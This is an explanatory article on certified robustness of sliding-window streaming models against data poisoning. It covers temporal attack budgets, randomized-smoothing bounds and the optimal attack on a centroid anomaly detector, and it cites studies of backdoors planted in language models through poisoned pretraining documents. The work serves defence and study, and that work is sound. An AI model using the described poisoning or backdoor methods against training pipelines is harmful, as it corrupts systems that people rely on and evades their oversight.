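# Provable robustness of sliding-window streaming models against data poisoning

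## What is a poisoned data stream, and what does a guarantee against it say?

In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts, alters or removes some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. A data stream is data that arrives in time order, singly or in batches. Operators of spam filters and malware detectors keep retraining them on a stream of new data, some of which an attacker may have planted. One way to limit the harm is to train each new model only on a recent stretch of the stream, called a sliding window, so that old data, poisoned or not, drops out. Research on the provable robustness of such models tries to prove mathematically how much an attacker with specified capabilities can achieve.

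### A headline classifier that starts again every month

A news site might use a model to sort its headlines into categories. For example, the model should label "How To Overcome Post-Travel Blues" as "travel". Misra (2022), in *News Category Dataset*, collected 210,294 dated headlines in 42 categories from the American site HuffPost. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, used 191,939 of these headlines, in 41 categories, to simulate a site that updates its model every month. The headlines cover the 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017, with about 2,703 per month. Each month, the simulated site trains a model only on headlines from earlier months and uses it to label the current month's headlines.

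Here the *period*, the time between two model updates, is one month, and the window length, w, is measured in months. With w = 6, the model that labels the headlines of January 2017 has been trained only on those of July to December 2016. Retraining *from scratch* means that this model starts with fresh parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and keeps nothing from earlier models. Anything it does keep is *carried-over state*. The models in the simulation are not quite trained from scratch, because they all share a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, which turns each headline into a list of 768 numbers. Only the final layer, which maps those numbers to categories, starts anew each month.

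Sites retrain their models because of *drift*, which is non-malicious change over time in the data or in the correct answers. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance when new names and topics enter the headlines. In label shift, the proportions of the categories change. HuffPost published a lot on wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013, but by 2017, as Misra shows, its focus had moved to politics, world news and entertainment. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a headline about a television star who has since run for office may now belong under politics instead of entertainment. A model that nobody updates gets worse under drift. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports that a forum-question classifier trained once declined gradually over 52 weeks, while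 a version retrained every 13 weeks improved sharply after each update.

Retraining a model does not require discarding old data. Holzinger and Colletti train each of their models on the whole history up to its date, and regard this as the realistic practice. Using a window is a separate choice, which can lower or raise accuracy even when nobody attacks, depending on how fast old headlines go stale. Accuracy without an attack is called *clean accuracy*. In Wang and Feizi's simulation, the model with a one-month window reached a clean accuracy of 54.09% on the 91,329 headlines from February 2015 onward, which is modest but far better than guessing among 41 categories.

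### What the attacker wants

A *poisoned sample* is a training sample that an attacker has inserted, altered or removed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's aim. An *untargeted* attack, which the taxonomy calls an availability attack, degrades the model's overall performance. For example, someone might submit hundreds of headlines to the news site under random categories. A *targeted* attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, so that, say, one forthcoming story about a company's losses is classified as "good news". A *backdoor* attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger. For example, the model might put any headline containing a certain odd phrase in the attacker's chosen category and classify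 all other headlines correctly.

Untargeted attacks usually show up in routine accuracy checks. The other two can leave average accuracy almost untouched, which makes them harder to notice.

All three differ from tampering with a finished model's inputs. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish poisoning, which interferes with the model while it is learning, from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after deployment.

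Few cases of poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory. In those that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers made their poison after the model's release, knowing that the model would go on learning. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Others submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, would misclassify that ransomware family.

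### What a certificate proves

The evidence for many defences against poisoning is experimental. Their designers test them against the attacks they know about and report that the attacks fail. This is weak evidence, because attackers respond to defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers working on the related problem of doctored inputs circumvented 13 existing defences and urged designers to test each new defence with attacks made for it. Vassilev and colleagues also report that some methods for filtering out poisoned samples, most of them designed for image classifiers, were ineffective against certain backdoors in malware classifiers.

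A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, or can lower performance by more than a stated amount. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a definition for single predictions. Write S for the training set, x for the input, and g(S, x) for the label that a model trained on S assigns to x. Let B(S) be the set of all training sets that the attacker could make out of S without exceeding the budget. In a version that leaves x itself alone (theirs also lets the attacker doctor x), the prediction is robust if

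g(S′, x) = g(S, x) for every S′ in B(S).

The definition doesn't specify an attack method, so the proof covers any attack that stays within the budget, including ones not yet invented. It doesn't cover attacks that exceed the budget, even crude ones.

This equation requires only that the answer stay the same, even if it is wrong. Wang and Feizi use a stricter condition, under which the model must give the *true* label after every permitted attack. Papers that report a single score usually combine the two requirements. For example, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines *certified accuracy* as the percentage of inputs that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for. Suppose a model labels 100 headlines and gets 54 right. If 60 of its answers carry a certificate, and 45 of those 60 are correct, its clean accuracy is 54% and its certified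 accuracy is 45%. The "robust fraction" in Wang and Feizi's simulation is a score of this kind, with the attacker's budget measured in months. At a budget of zero, it equals clean accuracy.

A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists, so the 40 headlines without one in the example above are not known to be vulnerable. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, explain this with two terms from software verification. A method is *sound* if every certificate it issues is valid, and *complete* if it also finds a certificate wherever the prediction really is safe. Soundness is essential, but completeness is computationally demanding. Their own method has both properties, but they obtained exact results only for small linear models, with one fixed random seed and one fixed order of the training data. *Abstract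 Gradient Training* (2025) gives up completeness to handle larger models. It tracks a range of values that contains every set of parameters the attacker could produce, but the range can grow so wide that the resulting bound is useless.

### One headline, or the average over all of them

Some guarantees concern a single prediction. Others concern performance over the whole stream, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who has to rely on them. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, give the model a score f between 0 and 1 at each of t steps and bound the average,

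Z = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ) / t.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) also gives an upper bound on the long-run average loss (a measure of error) for an attacker who may watch the model learn and adapt the attack in response.

Suppose it were proved that no permitted attack could lower the headline classifier's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Over 91,329 headlines, that still allows about 1,800 additional errors, and the attacker may choose where they fall, so the bound does not protect the one headline that a targeted attack aims at. A certificate for that headline would protect it, and certificates for individual headlines also give a lower bound on overall accuracy. If 45% of all headlines are both correctly classified and certified, accuracy cannot fall below 45% under any attack within the budget. A bound on average accuracy does not guarantee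 that any particular prediction is safe. This makes it easier to satisfy, and average accuracy is the quantity of interest against an untargeted attacker.

### Two things that go by the name of window

The two papers from 2023 share a co-author, Soheil Feizi, and much of their vocabulary, but their windows contain different things. In Wang and Feizi the window holds *training data*, the dated headlines from which a model learns, while in Kumar and colleagues it holds *inputs at prediction time*. Kumar and colleagues consider a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. It makes each prediction from the last w items of a stream, for example the past few seconds of audio in speech recognition. The attacker distorts items before they reach the model, subject to a limit ε on the average size of the distortion. The defender adds random noise to every input, and the paper proves that the attacker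 can then lower average performance by at most w × ψ(ε), where ψ is a function that depends on the noise, so a shorter window gives a better guarantee.

The closest equivalent on the news site would be a classifier, trained once, that uses the last five headlines when labelling the next. Someone who rewords one headline can disturb the few predictions whose window includes it, without changing the model's parameters. A poisoned headline in a *training* window changes the parameters, and potentially every prediction the month's model makes. The formula w × ψ(ε) therefore does not apply to poisoned training data, even though it also favours short windows.

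### Four ways to limit an attacker

No defence can guarantee anything against an attacker who can rewrite all the data at all times. Every certificate therefore needs a budget, which limits what the attacker can change. The poisoning literature has four main ways to set one.

The most common measure of an attack's size is the number of poisoned samples. Wang and Feizi, summarizing earlier work, count the insertions and removals needed to turn the clean training set into the poisoned one, so an altered headline counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. Sosnin and colleagues count it as one modified sample. Certified numbers from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

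The second is the *poisoned share*, ν, the fraction of arriving samples that the attacker controls. Bose and colleagues assume that each new sample comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ν, as it would if a small fraction of a large user base were malicious. An attacker with a 1% share can keep poisoning the stream for as long as it runs, whereas one with a budget of 100 samples eventually runs out.

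It is an open empirical question whether an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents sufficed at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents the attack failed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a different backdoor that needed far more poison. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the training set, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at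 the end of training, compared with 20% when the share was ten times higher. Those figures come from one training run per setting. Still, the amount of poison needed seems to vary enormously with the behaviour the attacker wants, so a defender who has to fix a number or a share in advance has little evidence for choosing one.

Wang and Feizi propose to count time instead. Each sample in their framework has a *birth date*, the period in which it became available for collection. Let P be the set of all samples that the attacker inserted or removed, let t stand for the birth date of a sample in P, and let T be the period in which data collection ends. Then

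earliness = T − min t + 1

duration = max t − min t + 1

where the minimum and maximum run over all samples in P. *Earliness* is how many periods before the end of data collection the attack began. *Duration* is the number of periods from the first poisoned sample to the last. Both counts include the periods at either end.

Suppose an attacker plants 40 headlines in each of March, April and May 2016 and then stops, and consider the model for January 2017, whose data collection ends in December 2016. If February 2012 is month 0, the first poisoned headline dates from month 49, the last from month 51, and collection ends in month 58. Earliness is 58 − 49 + 1 = 10 months, and duration is 51 − 49 + 1 = 3 months. With about 2,700 headlines arriving each month, the same attack looks like this under the four budgets:

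| Budget | What it limits | The attack of March to May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Samples inserted or removed | 120 headlines |
| Share (ν) | Fraction of arriving samples under the attacker's control | About 1.5% during the attack, 0.4% over all of 2016 |
| Earliness | Time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection | 10 months |
| Duration | Time from the first poisoned sample to the last | 3 months |

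A pause in April would not shorten the duration, because the formula uses only the first and last dates. For the February model, which also collects the January headlines, earliness rises to 11 while duration stays at 3. Duration cannot exceed earliness, because no poisoned sample in the training set dates from after the end of collection. A guarantee against every attack of up to six months' duration therefore also covers every attack of up to six months' earliness. The reverse does not hold, because a short attack can have begun long ago, as the one in the table did.

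The argument for measuring an attacker's budget in time is that an attacker can buy more samples but not an earlier start. Wang and Feizi point out that existing defences often tolerate only a very small amount of poison, for instance 0.1% of the training set or less. In a twelve-month window of headlines, 0.1% is about 32 items. Where a model learns from the open internet, an attacker can post more, and where it learns from users, one person can pose as many users. These extra samples may cost almost nothing. If a prediction by the January model is certified up to an earliness of six months, an attacker who wants to change it must have begun by June 2016. Provided dates cannot be forged, an attacker who starts in October is too late, even with unlimited resources.

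The certificate must hold even if the attacker inserts or removes any number of samples during the permitted months, or replaces every headline the site received. But time is a poor measure of a patient attacker's effort, because someone who adds three headlines a month for years does little work yet exceeds any limit on earliness or duration that a defender could realistically certify. A defender can combine a budget for time with one for the number of samples. Wang and Feizi note that their defence, a vote among models from different periods, also gives a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned samples, as long as each model learns from a short window.

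## How far does one poisoned item reach when the model forgets old data?

Suppose the news site trains each month's model from scratch on the previous six months of headlines, and an attacker plants a headline in March 2016. The planted headline is in the training data of the models for April to September. The October model trains only on headlines from April to September, so it is exactly the model the site would have had without the March attack. In general, if each model trains on the previous w periods, an item from one period can affect at most w successive models. The same limit applies to deleting an item, because the item would have left the window after w models anyway.

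A longer attack affects more models. An attack that lasts d periods affects w + d − 1 models, with the first coming one period after the attack starts and the last coming w periods after it ends. The attack of March to May 2016 has d = 3, so it affects the eight models for April to November.

The argument applies to almost any learning algorithm, provided that each model depends only on the data in its own window. It therefore fails for models that start from the weights of earlier ones. Wang and Feizi also require training to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. They assume that an attacker cannot set a sample's date directly, but they allow for an attacker who changes it indirectly, for example by blocking a clean headline in March and submitting it again in May. Their framework counts this as a removal in March and an insertion in May, so the effects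 expire when the May data do.

### From one item to the whole stream

The same reasoning gives a bound for the long run. For this count, treat each period's data as a single item, so that ν is the share of *periods* in which the attacker touched at least one sample. Out of N periods, νN are poisoned. Each of them reaches at most w models, so the attacker affects at most wνN of the N models:

share of affected models ≤ wν.

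If an operator retrains a model every day on the last 30 days of data, and an attacker poisons one day a year, then wν = 30/365, and the poison affects at most 30 of the year's 365 models, or 8.2%. Suppose the model labels the same number of headlines each day, with a clean accuracy of 54%. If all 30 affected models get every headline wrong, average accuracy for the year falls by 54% × 8.2%, or about 4.4 percentage points. This holds however many samples the attacker plants that day.

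The bound must cover the most harmful spacing of poisoned days. Twelve poisoned days in a row affect 41 models, but twelve spaced 30 days apart affect 360, and a thirteenth is enough to reach all 365. Once ν reaches 1/w, which here is one day in 30, the bound equals 1 and guarantees nothing. An attacker active one day a month can therefore influence every model the operator deploys. An attacker who inserts one sample every day has ν = 1 by this count, even if those samples are a tiny fraction of the data.

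### An attacker between the stream and the model

Under the counting bound, every model the attacker has touched counts as lost, even if the attacker changed only one word in one headline. A finer bound would account for the size of the change. Kumar and colleagues prove such a bound, but for a model with fixed parameters whose window holds inputs at prediction time.

Their attacker, a man in the middle between the stream and the model, knows the model's parameters and can wait for a critical moment, such as an autonomous car approaching a stop sign. Write x₁, …, xₜ for the items, x′ᵢ for the altered version of xᵢ, and d for a measure of the distance between the two. The budget ε limits the average distance over the stream:

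(d(x₁, x′₁) + … + d(xₜ, x′ₜ)) / t ≤ ε.

The attacker can thus distort one item heavily by leaving others alone.

The defender adds noise to every item, a form of *randomized smoothing*, which makes a model's average output change only gradually as its input changes. The usual version runs the model on up to a million noisy copies of one input and combines the answers, which is too slow for high-frequency trading or driving. Kumar and colleagues use one noisy copy per input, so a prediction takes no more computation than before. The tradeoff is that their guarantee covers only expected performance, averaged over the noise the defender might have drawn.

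Noise helps because it blurs the difference between the original item and the altered one. If the noise is large compared with the distortion, the noisy versions of the two items have nearly the same probability distribution. *Total variation* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The proof needs a function ψ such that the total variation between the noisy versions of two items at distance d is at most ψ(d). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and ordinary straight-line distance,

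ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. It rises from 0 towards 1, steeply at first and then ever more slowly. That shape, which mathematicians call concave, matters for the last step of the proof.

### Why the loss is at most wψ(ε)

Let f̃ be the expected score at one step, between 0 and 1, and take a window of only two items. The attack changes both, and the change in the score splits into two parts:

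f̃(x₁, x₂) − f̃(x′₁, x′₂) = [f̃(x₁, x₂) − f̃(x′₁, x₂)] + [f̃(x′₁, x₂) − f̃(x′₁, x′₂)].

The two middle terms cancel, which is why such a sum is called telescoping. Within each bracket only one item differs. After averaging over the noise in the other item, the score is a function of a single noisy item, with values between 0 and 1. The expected value of such a function cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation. The first bracket is therefore at most ψ(d(x₁, x′₁)) and the second at most ψ(d(x₂, x′₂)). Splitting a window of w items in the same way gives the lemma:

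change in the score at step i ≤ sum of ψ(d(xⱼ, x′ⱼ)) over all items j in the window.

In this argument, the altered items are fixed and the noise is random, so the argument does not cover an attacker who sees the noise before choosing the next distortion.

Next, average the lemma over all t steps. Each item is in at most w windows, by the same count as for expiring poison, so the average loss is at most w times the average of ψ(d(xⱼ, x′ⱼ)). The remaining step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. The average distance is at most ε, so

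loss in average performance ≤ w ψ(ε).

For example, with σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, ψ(ε) is about 0.066. An attacker who uses the same budget to distort one item in ten by 1.0 gets an average of only 0.060, so concentrating the distortion does not beat the bound.

At these settings, the certified loss is at most 0.13 for w = 2 and 0.66 for w = 10. At w = 16 the formula gives 1.06, which guarantees nothing because the score cannot fall by more than 1. In practice, the bound stops being useful earlier, when the certified loss reaches the model's score without an attack.

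The bound does not depend on t, the length of the stream. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning, where each decision can depend on the whole history and the guarantees get worse as the stream grows. They also prove the same bound for a stronger attacker, who can alter an item separately in every window that contains it. This attacker's budget is an average over all w appearances of each item.

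### How much of the bound is slack

Kumar and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. For w = 1, they compare it with the standard certificate for single images, which depends on the probability p that the noisy model is right without an attack. Under that certificate, an attacker can lower this probability by at most p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Kumar and colleagues describe the gap between the two bounds as small, which it is in absolute terms. But for p = 0.9 and the settings above, the image certificate limits the loss to 0.032, about half of the 0.066 that their bound allows. In a long window, the factor w multiplies any such gap.

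The telescoping step is also loose because it adds up the effects of the w items separately. Rose and Oprea use the sharper fact that, with Gaussian noise, the total variation between two collections of noisy items depends only on their combined distance, the square root of the sum of the squared distances. This combined distance is never more than the plain sum of the distances. Averaged over the stream, the plain sum within a window is at most wε, so Jensen's inequality bounds the loss by ψ(wε). Neither paper states this version for streams, but it follows directly from their results. It is never worse than wψ(ε) and never exceeds 1. If the attacker must keep every item within ε, not just the average, the combined distance is at most √w × ε and the bound drops much further.

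| Window length w | wψ(ε), as Kumar and colleagues prove it | ψ(wε), same budget, whole window at once | ψ(√w ε), every item within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.06 (empty) | 0.82 | 0.26 |

All entries use Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1. The middle column improves little on the left one because an attacker with an average budget can put all of it into one item per window. With w = 10, moving ten items by 0.1 each gives a combined distance of 0.32, whereas moving a single item by 1.0 gives 1.0. A long window therefore weakens the guarantee in large part because the attacker can concentrate the budget on one item, and a defender who can rule out large distortions of single items gets a far better guarantee.

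### Tests on speech and movement

Kumar and colleagues tested their certificate on two tasks, using convolutional neural networks that they trained on noisy data. The first task was to recognize spoken digits. They joined one-second recordings of the words "zero" to "nine" into long clips, with background noise such as a running tap in between, and added "noise" as an eleventh class. Each item was a vector of 4,000 numbers, or a quarter of a second of sound. The second task was to distinguish six activities, including standing, walking and walking upstairs, from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Each item was 250 readings of six signals, or five seconds of data. The main experiments used w = 2.

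Because w counts items, even a window of two contains 8,000 numbers when the items are speech. If an attacker spreads a distortion of size 0.1 evenly over the 4,000 numbers of one speech item, each number changes by only about 0.0016, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The speech experiments used noise levels from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.8. At w = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a certified loss of 0.77 with the weakest noise and 0.10 with the strongest. The movement experiments used σ between 4 and 10, on signals first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 1, their certified loss is 0.20 with the weakest noise and 0.08 with the strongest. All these losses are relative to the *noisy* model. More noise reduces the loss an attacker can cause but generally makes the model worse even without an attack, so the best certificate for each budget comes from a different noise level.

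The team also attacked their own models. In the first setting, where the attacker can alter each item only once, the attack changed only the newest item because the model had already received the older ones. It searched for the smallest distortion that would cause a mistake and applied it only if the running average stayed within ε. In the second setting, the attack could alter each window separately. The smoothed models always performed better under attack than the certificates guaranteed. A correct proof implies this, so the result is mainly a check for implementation errors. On the movement task, the attack on each window separately was much stronger and brought performance closer to the certified level, so the bound is tighter for that attacker than for one who can alter each item only once.

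Shorter windows gave better certificates, consistent with the formula. The attacker in these experiments altered the inputs to trained models, not their training data, so the results don't show how poisoning would affect a retrained headline classifier.

### Two later studies of windowed inputs

Two studies from 2026 address problems that the average bound leaves open. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) certify single windows for anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when the anomaly score of a sliding window of measurements exceeds a threshold. They argue that ordinary distance is the wrong way to limit an attacker's changes to such data, because a slight delay can put a signal far from the original without changing anything meaningful. They instead use *dynamic time warping*, a distance measured after stretching or shifting the two signals in time to line them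 up.

Their method starts with a smoothing certificate of radius r in ordinary distance and converts it into a radius e in time-warping distance:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise.

Both M and R measure how much the signal varies within the time shift that the warping allows, M at the most variable moment and R over the whole window. With r = 1, R = 0.6 and M = 0.3, the certified radius is about 0.55. A signal that varies fast has a large R, and there is no certificate once R reaches r. Under attacks that exploit time warping, Liu and colleagues report an F1-score (which penalizes both missed anomalies and false alarms) up to 18.7% better than models with an ordinary certificate achieve. Their guarantee protects a particular alarm but doesn't limit how many windows the attacker may distort.

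The other study has no certificate, but it shows how one distortion carries over from window to window. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that helps operators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. As a crystal rotates, the classifier reads a sliding window of two beam-loss signals, which advances one reading at a time. Overlapping windows share readings, so the team required the attacker to distort a shared reading identically in all of them, as in the first setting of Kumar and colleagues. In a proof-of-concept test on one recorded scan, a single small distortion suppressed the correct answer in all 16 successive windows it targeted.

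Fink and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the classifier. Its accuracy was 93.9% without an attack and 79.4% under attack, and further training on attacked examples raised the accuracy under attack to 86.2%. A stronger attack could lower both accuracies under attack. Formal verification was difficult because the system rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation before classifying it, and verification tools need special handling for that step. Smoothing would avoid this obstacle because the proof by Kumar and colleagues works for any score between 0 and 1, however the system processes the noisy signal. But the windows at CERN can contain 630 readings. If each reading counts as one item, the certified loss is wψ(ε) with w = 630, which is uninformative unless ψ(ε) is below 0.0016.

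### If the function were "train on it, then predict"

The proof does not depend on what happens inside the function, so it may also apply to poisoned training data. The window would hold labelled training samples, and the score at each step would be the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the noisy window. This score is still between 0 and 1, so the lemma and the theorem still apply. Kumar and colleagues do not take this step, and what follows is an extrapolation from their proof. Rose and Oprea treat training and prediction as one function, but for a single fixed training set.

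Labels are the first difficulty. An attacker can change "politics" to "travel" without touching the headline, and Gaussian noise on the headline doesn't hide that, so the defender would have to randomize the labels too. Suppose the defender keeps each label with probability 1 − γ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from the 41 categories. The total variation distance between two different labels, once randomized, is then 1 − γ. Reducing it to 0.1 would mean redrawing 90% of all labels, which would leave little to learn from. Rose and Oprea used much milder label noise in their image experiments, and it improved on their noise-free baseline only for tasks with two classes.

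The length of the window is a bigger problem. On the news site, even a one-month window has w = 2,703. With σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, wψ(ε) is about 180, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound would be below 1 only if the average distortion were under a thousandth of σ. The sharper formulas don't help, because even if every headline stays within ε, ψ(√w ε) is above 0.999. Retraining less often makes no difference either. With monthly retraining, each headline affects fewer models, but the average is also over fewer models, and the two effects cancel exactly.

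If the defender counts whole months as items, w is 1 or 6 again, but the distance between a clean month and a poisoned one becomes the combined distance over thousands of headlines. An attacker who can replace a month's data can make the two so different that their noisy versions hardly overlap, and the total variation is close to 1. The noise is then useless and can be left out. Without noise, the total variation is 0 for an untouched month and 1 for an altered one, so the average distance is the share ν of poisoned months, and the theorem reduces to the counting bound, a loss of at most wν.

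Noise can improve on the counting bound only when poisoned samples must stay close to the clean ones they replace. Rose and Oprea's experiments suggest that this advantage shrinks quickly as the allowed distance grows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, their certificates were much stronger than those for an unlimited attacker when each poisoned image could move by a distance of at most 1, but hardly better when it could move by 2. Someone who writes new headlines for a news site is close to the unlimited case. Both proofs also pair each sample with its altered version, so their poisoning budget doesn't match that of an attacker on the site, who can add headlines without replacing any.

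Training each model on a small random subset of the data did help in those experiments, because the subset is likely to miss most of the poison. In a test with backdoor attacks on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Rose and Oprea's combination of subsets and noise kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set had no useful certificate beyond 0.5%. Training on random subsets would also work for a stream. If an attacker has replaced 1% of the samples in a window, and the model learns from 50 samples drawn at random, the chance that those 50 include any poison is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Expected accuracy can then fall by at most about 39 percentage points, whether the window holds one month of headlines or twelve. But with 41 categories, 50 headlines give the model barely more than one example per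 category.

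## Does forgetting old data make a model easier to mislead?

A sliding window limits how long a poisoned sample can affect the model, but it also leaves fewer samples to learn from, so each one carries more weight. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this tradeoff in a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. They found that forgetting makes the attack much easier if the attacker supplies all the new data. If honest data also keep arriving, the attacker can push the model only up to a limit. The window's length affects how fast the attacker reaches that limit, but not the limit itself.

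### A detector that follows a running mean

Security systems use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like, to catch attacks that nobody has seen before. The one that Kloft and Laskov study represents each data point, such as a request to a web server, as a list of numbers x. It computes the mean c of the points in its memory, called the centre, and accepts a new point if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

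where r is a fixed radius. Accepted points enter the memory and shift the centre. The detector discards the points it rejects, so it also filters its own training data. The initial centre, c₀, comes from w clean points.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point A, such as a request that takes over the server, but A lies outside the accepted region. The attacker cannot alter stored data but can send new points, and always knows where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov think this knowledge is realistic, because someone who eavesdrops on the same traffic can compute roughly the same mean. The attacker sends points that the detector accepts, each of which moves the centre a little towards A, until A falls within the radius.

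*Displacement* measures the attacker's progress. Let a be the arrow of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A, and cᵢ the centre after i new points. Then

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

which is the distance the centre has moved towards A, counted in radii. If A starts at a distance of three radii from the centre, the attacker needs a displacement of 2.

Any point the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. Adding the point moves the centre by a small fraction of b, so the centre moves furthest towards A when b points straight at A and has length r. The best attack point is therefore x = c + ra, which lies on the edge of the accepted region in the direction of A.

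### Unlimited memory against a fixed memory

Nelson and Joseph had analysed a detector of this kind that never forgets in 2006. Suppose it starts with w points and the attacker supplies every point after that. The first attack point has a weight of 1/(w + 1) in the new mean, the next 1/(w + 2), and so on, and each moves the centre by its weight times one radius. Adding these up gives

Dᵢ = 1/(w + 1) + 1/(w + 2) + … + 1/(w + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/w).

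The attacker needs at least w(eᴰ − 1) points to reach a displacement of D. This minimum grows exponentially with D, because each point the attacker adds makes the centre harder to move. With w = 1,000, a displacement of 2 takes at least 6,390 points or so, and a displacement of 5 at least 147,000.

Those figures assume that the detector updates after every point. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, also covers a detector that retrains in batches. If it retrains T times during the attack, the attacker needs at least

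w[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1]

points. To move the centre by 2 radii in three retrainings takes 26,000 points, and in twelve about 7,900. The number approaches 6,390 as retraining becomes more frequent. An operator who retrains rarely thus makes a fast attack expensive, although a patient attacker can wait.

Nelson objects to unlimited memory because the detector adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. If it has stored 100,000 points and normal traffic then shifts, it needs another 100,000 points to move halfway to the new normal. Drift and poison move the detector's centre through the same formula, so a detector that resists one also resists the other.

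Kloft and Laskov therefore turn to a detector with a fixed memory of w points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point changes the centre by

c′ = c + (x − c)/w.

This is an update with a fixed learning rate, a type of learner for which certificates against adaptive attackers also exist. The best attack point lies exactly one radius ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/w radii, however many attack points came before. After i of them,

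Dᵢ = i/w.

A displacement of 2 now takes 2,000 points instead of 6,390, and a displacement of 5 takes 5,000 instead of 147,000.

### Which point to forget

A detector with a fixed memory needs a rule for making room for new points, and Kloft and Laskov compare four. The update above is *average-out*, which subtracts the current mean, weighted as one point, instead of removing an actual point, so the detector has to store only the centre. *Random-out* deletes a stored point at random. That point lies at the centre on average, so the expected displacement is again i/w. *Oldest-out* deletes the oldest point and is the true sliding window. *Nearest-out* deletes the stored point most similar to the new one.

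For oldest-out, Kloft and Laskov note that the attacker knows in advance which point will go, and conclude that the rule is about as weak as average-out. They give no formula for it, but one follows from their model. During the first w attack points, each new point lands at D + 1, measured in radii from c₀, and replaces a clean point that lies at 0 on average. The centre therefore advances by (D + 1)/w. In other words, D + 1 grows by a factor of 1 + 1/w each time, and after a full window of attack points

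D = (1 + 1/w)ʷ − 1 ≈ e − 1 ≈ 1.72.

Average-out would have reached only 1.

From then on, the points that drop out are the attacker's own, so the centre is the average of the last w attack points. If the attack advances steadily, the centre lies half a window's progress behind the newest point. The newest point is always one radius ahead of the centre, so half a window's progress equals one radius. The centre therefore moves 2 radii per window in the long run, twice as fast as under average-out. This agrees with the exact recurrence, which gives displacements of about 1.72, 3.67 and 5.67 radii after one, two and three windows.

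The same attack is also the best over the whole sequence. The centre is an average, so placing any point further forward moves the centre forward, which lets the attacker place every later point further forward too.

| Displacement the attacker needs | Unlimited memory | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 105 points | 100 points | 95 points |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
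| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

All entries are rounded and use w = 1,000. Forgetting matters a great deal for distant targets but hardly at all for near ones. For example, moving the model by 0.1 takes an attacker about the same effort in every column.

Under oldest-out, the centre can travel without limit even though every poisoned point expires after w further points. This is because the filter uses the current centre to decide which points may enter the memory, so each model affects the next. The expiry argument holds only if there is no such effect. After ten windows of attack, none of the first attack points remain, but the latest ones got in only because the earlier ones had moved the centre. Removing the filter would make the expiry argument hold again, but it would also let a single extreme point move the mean any distance.

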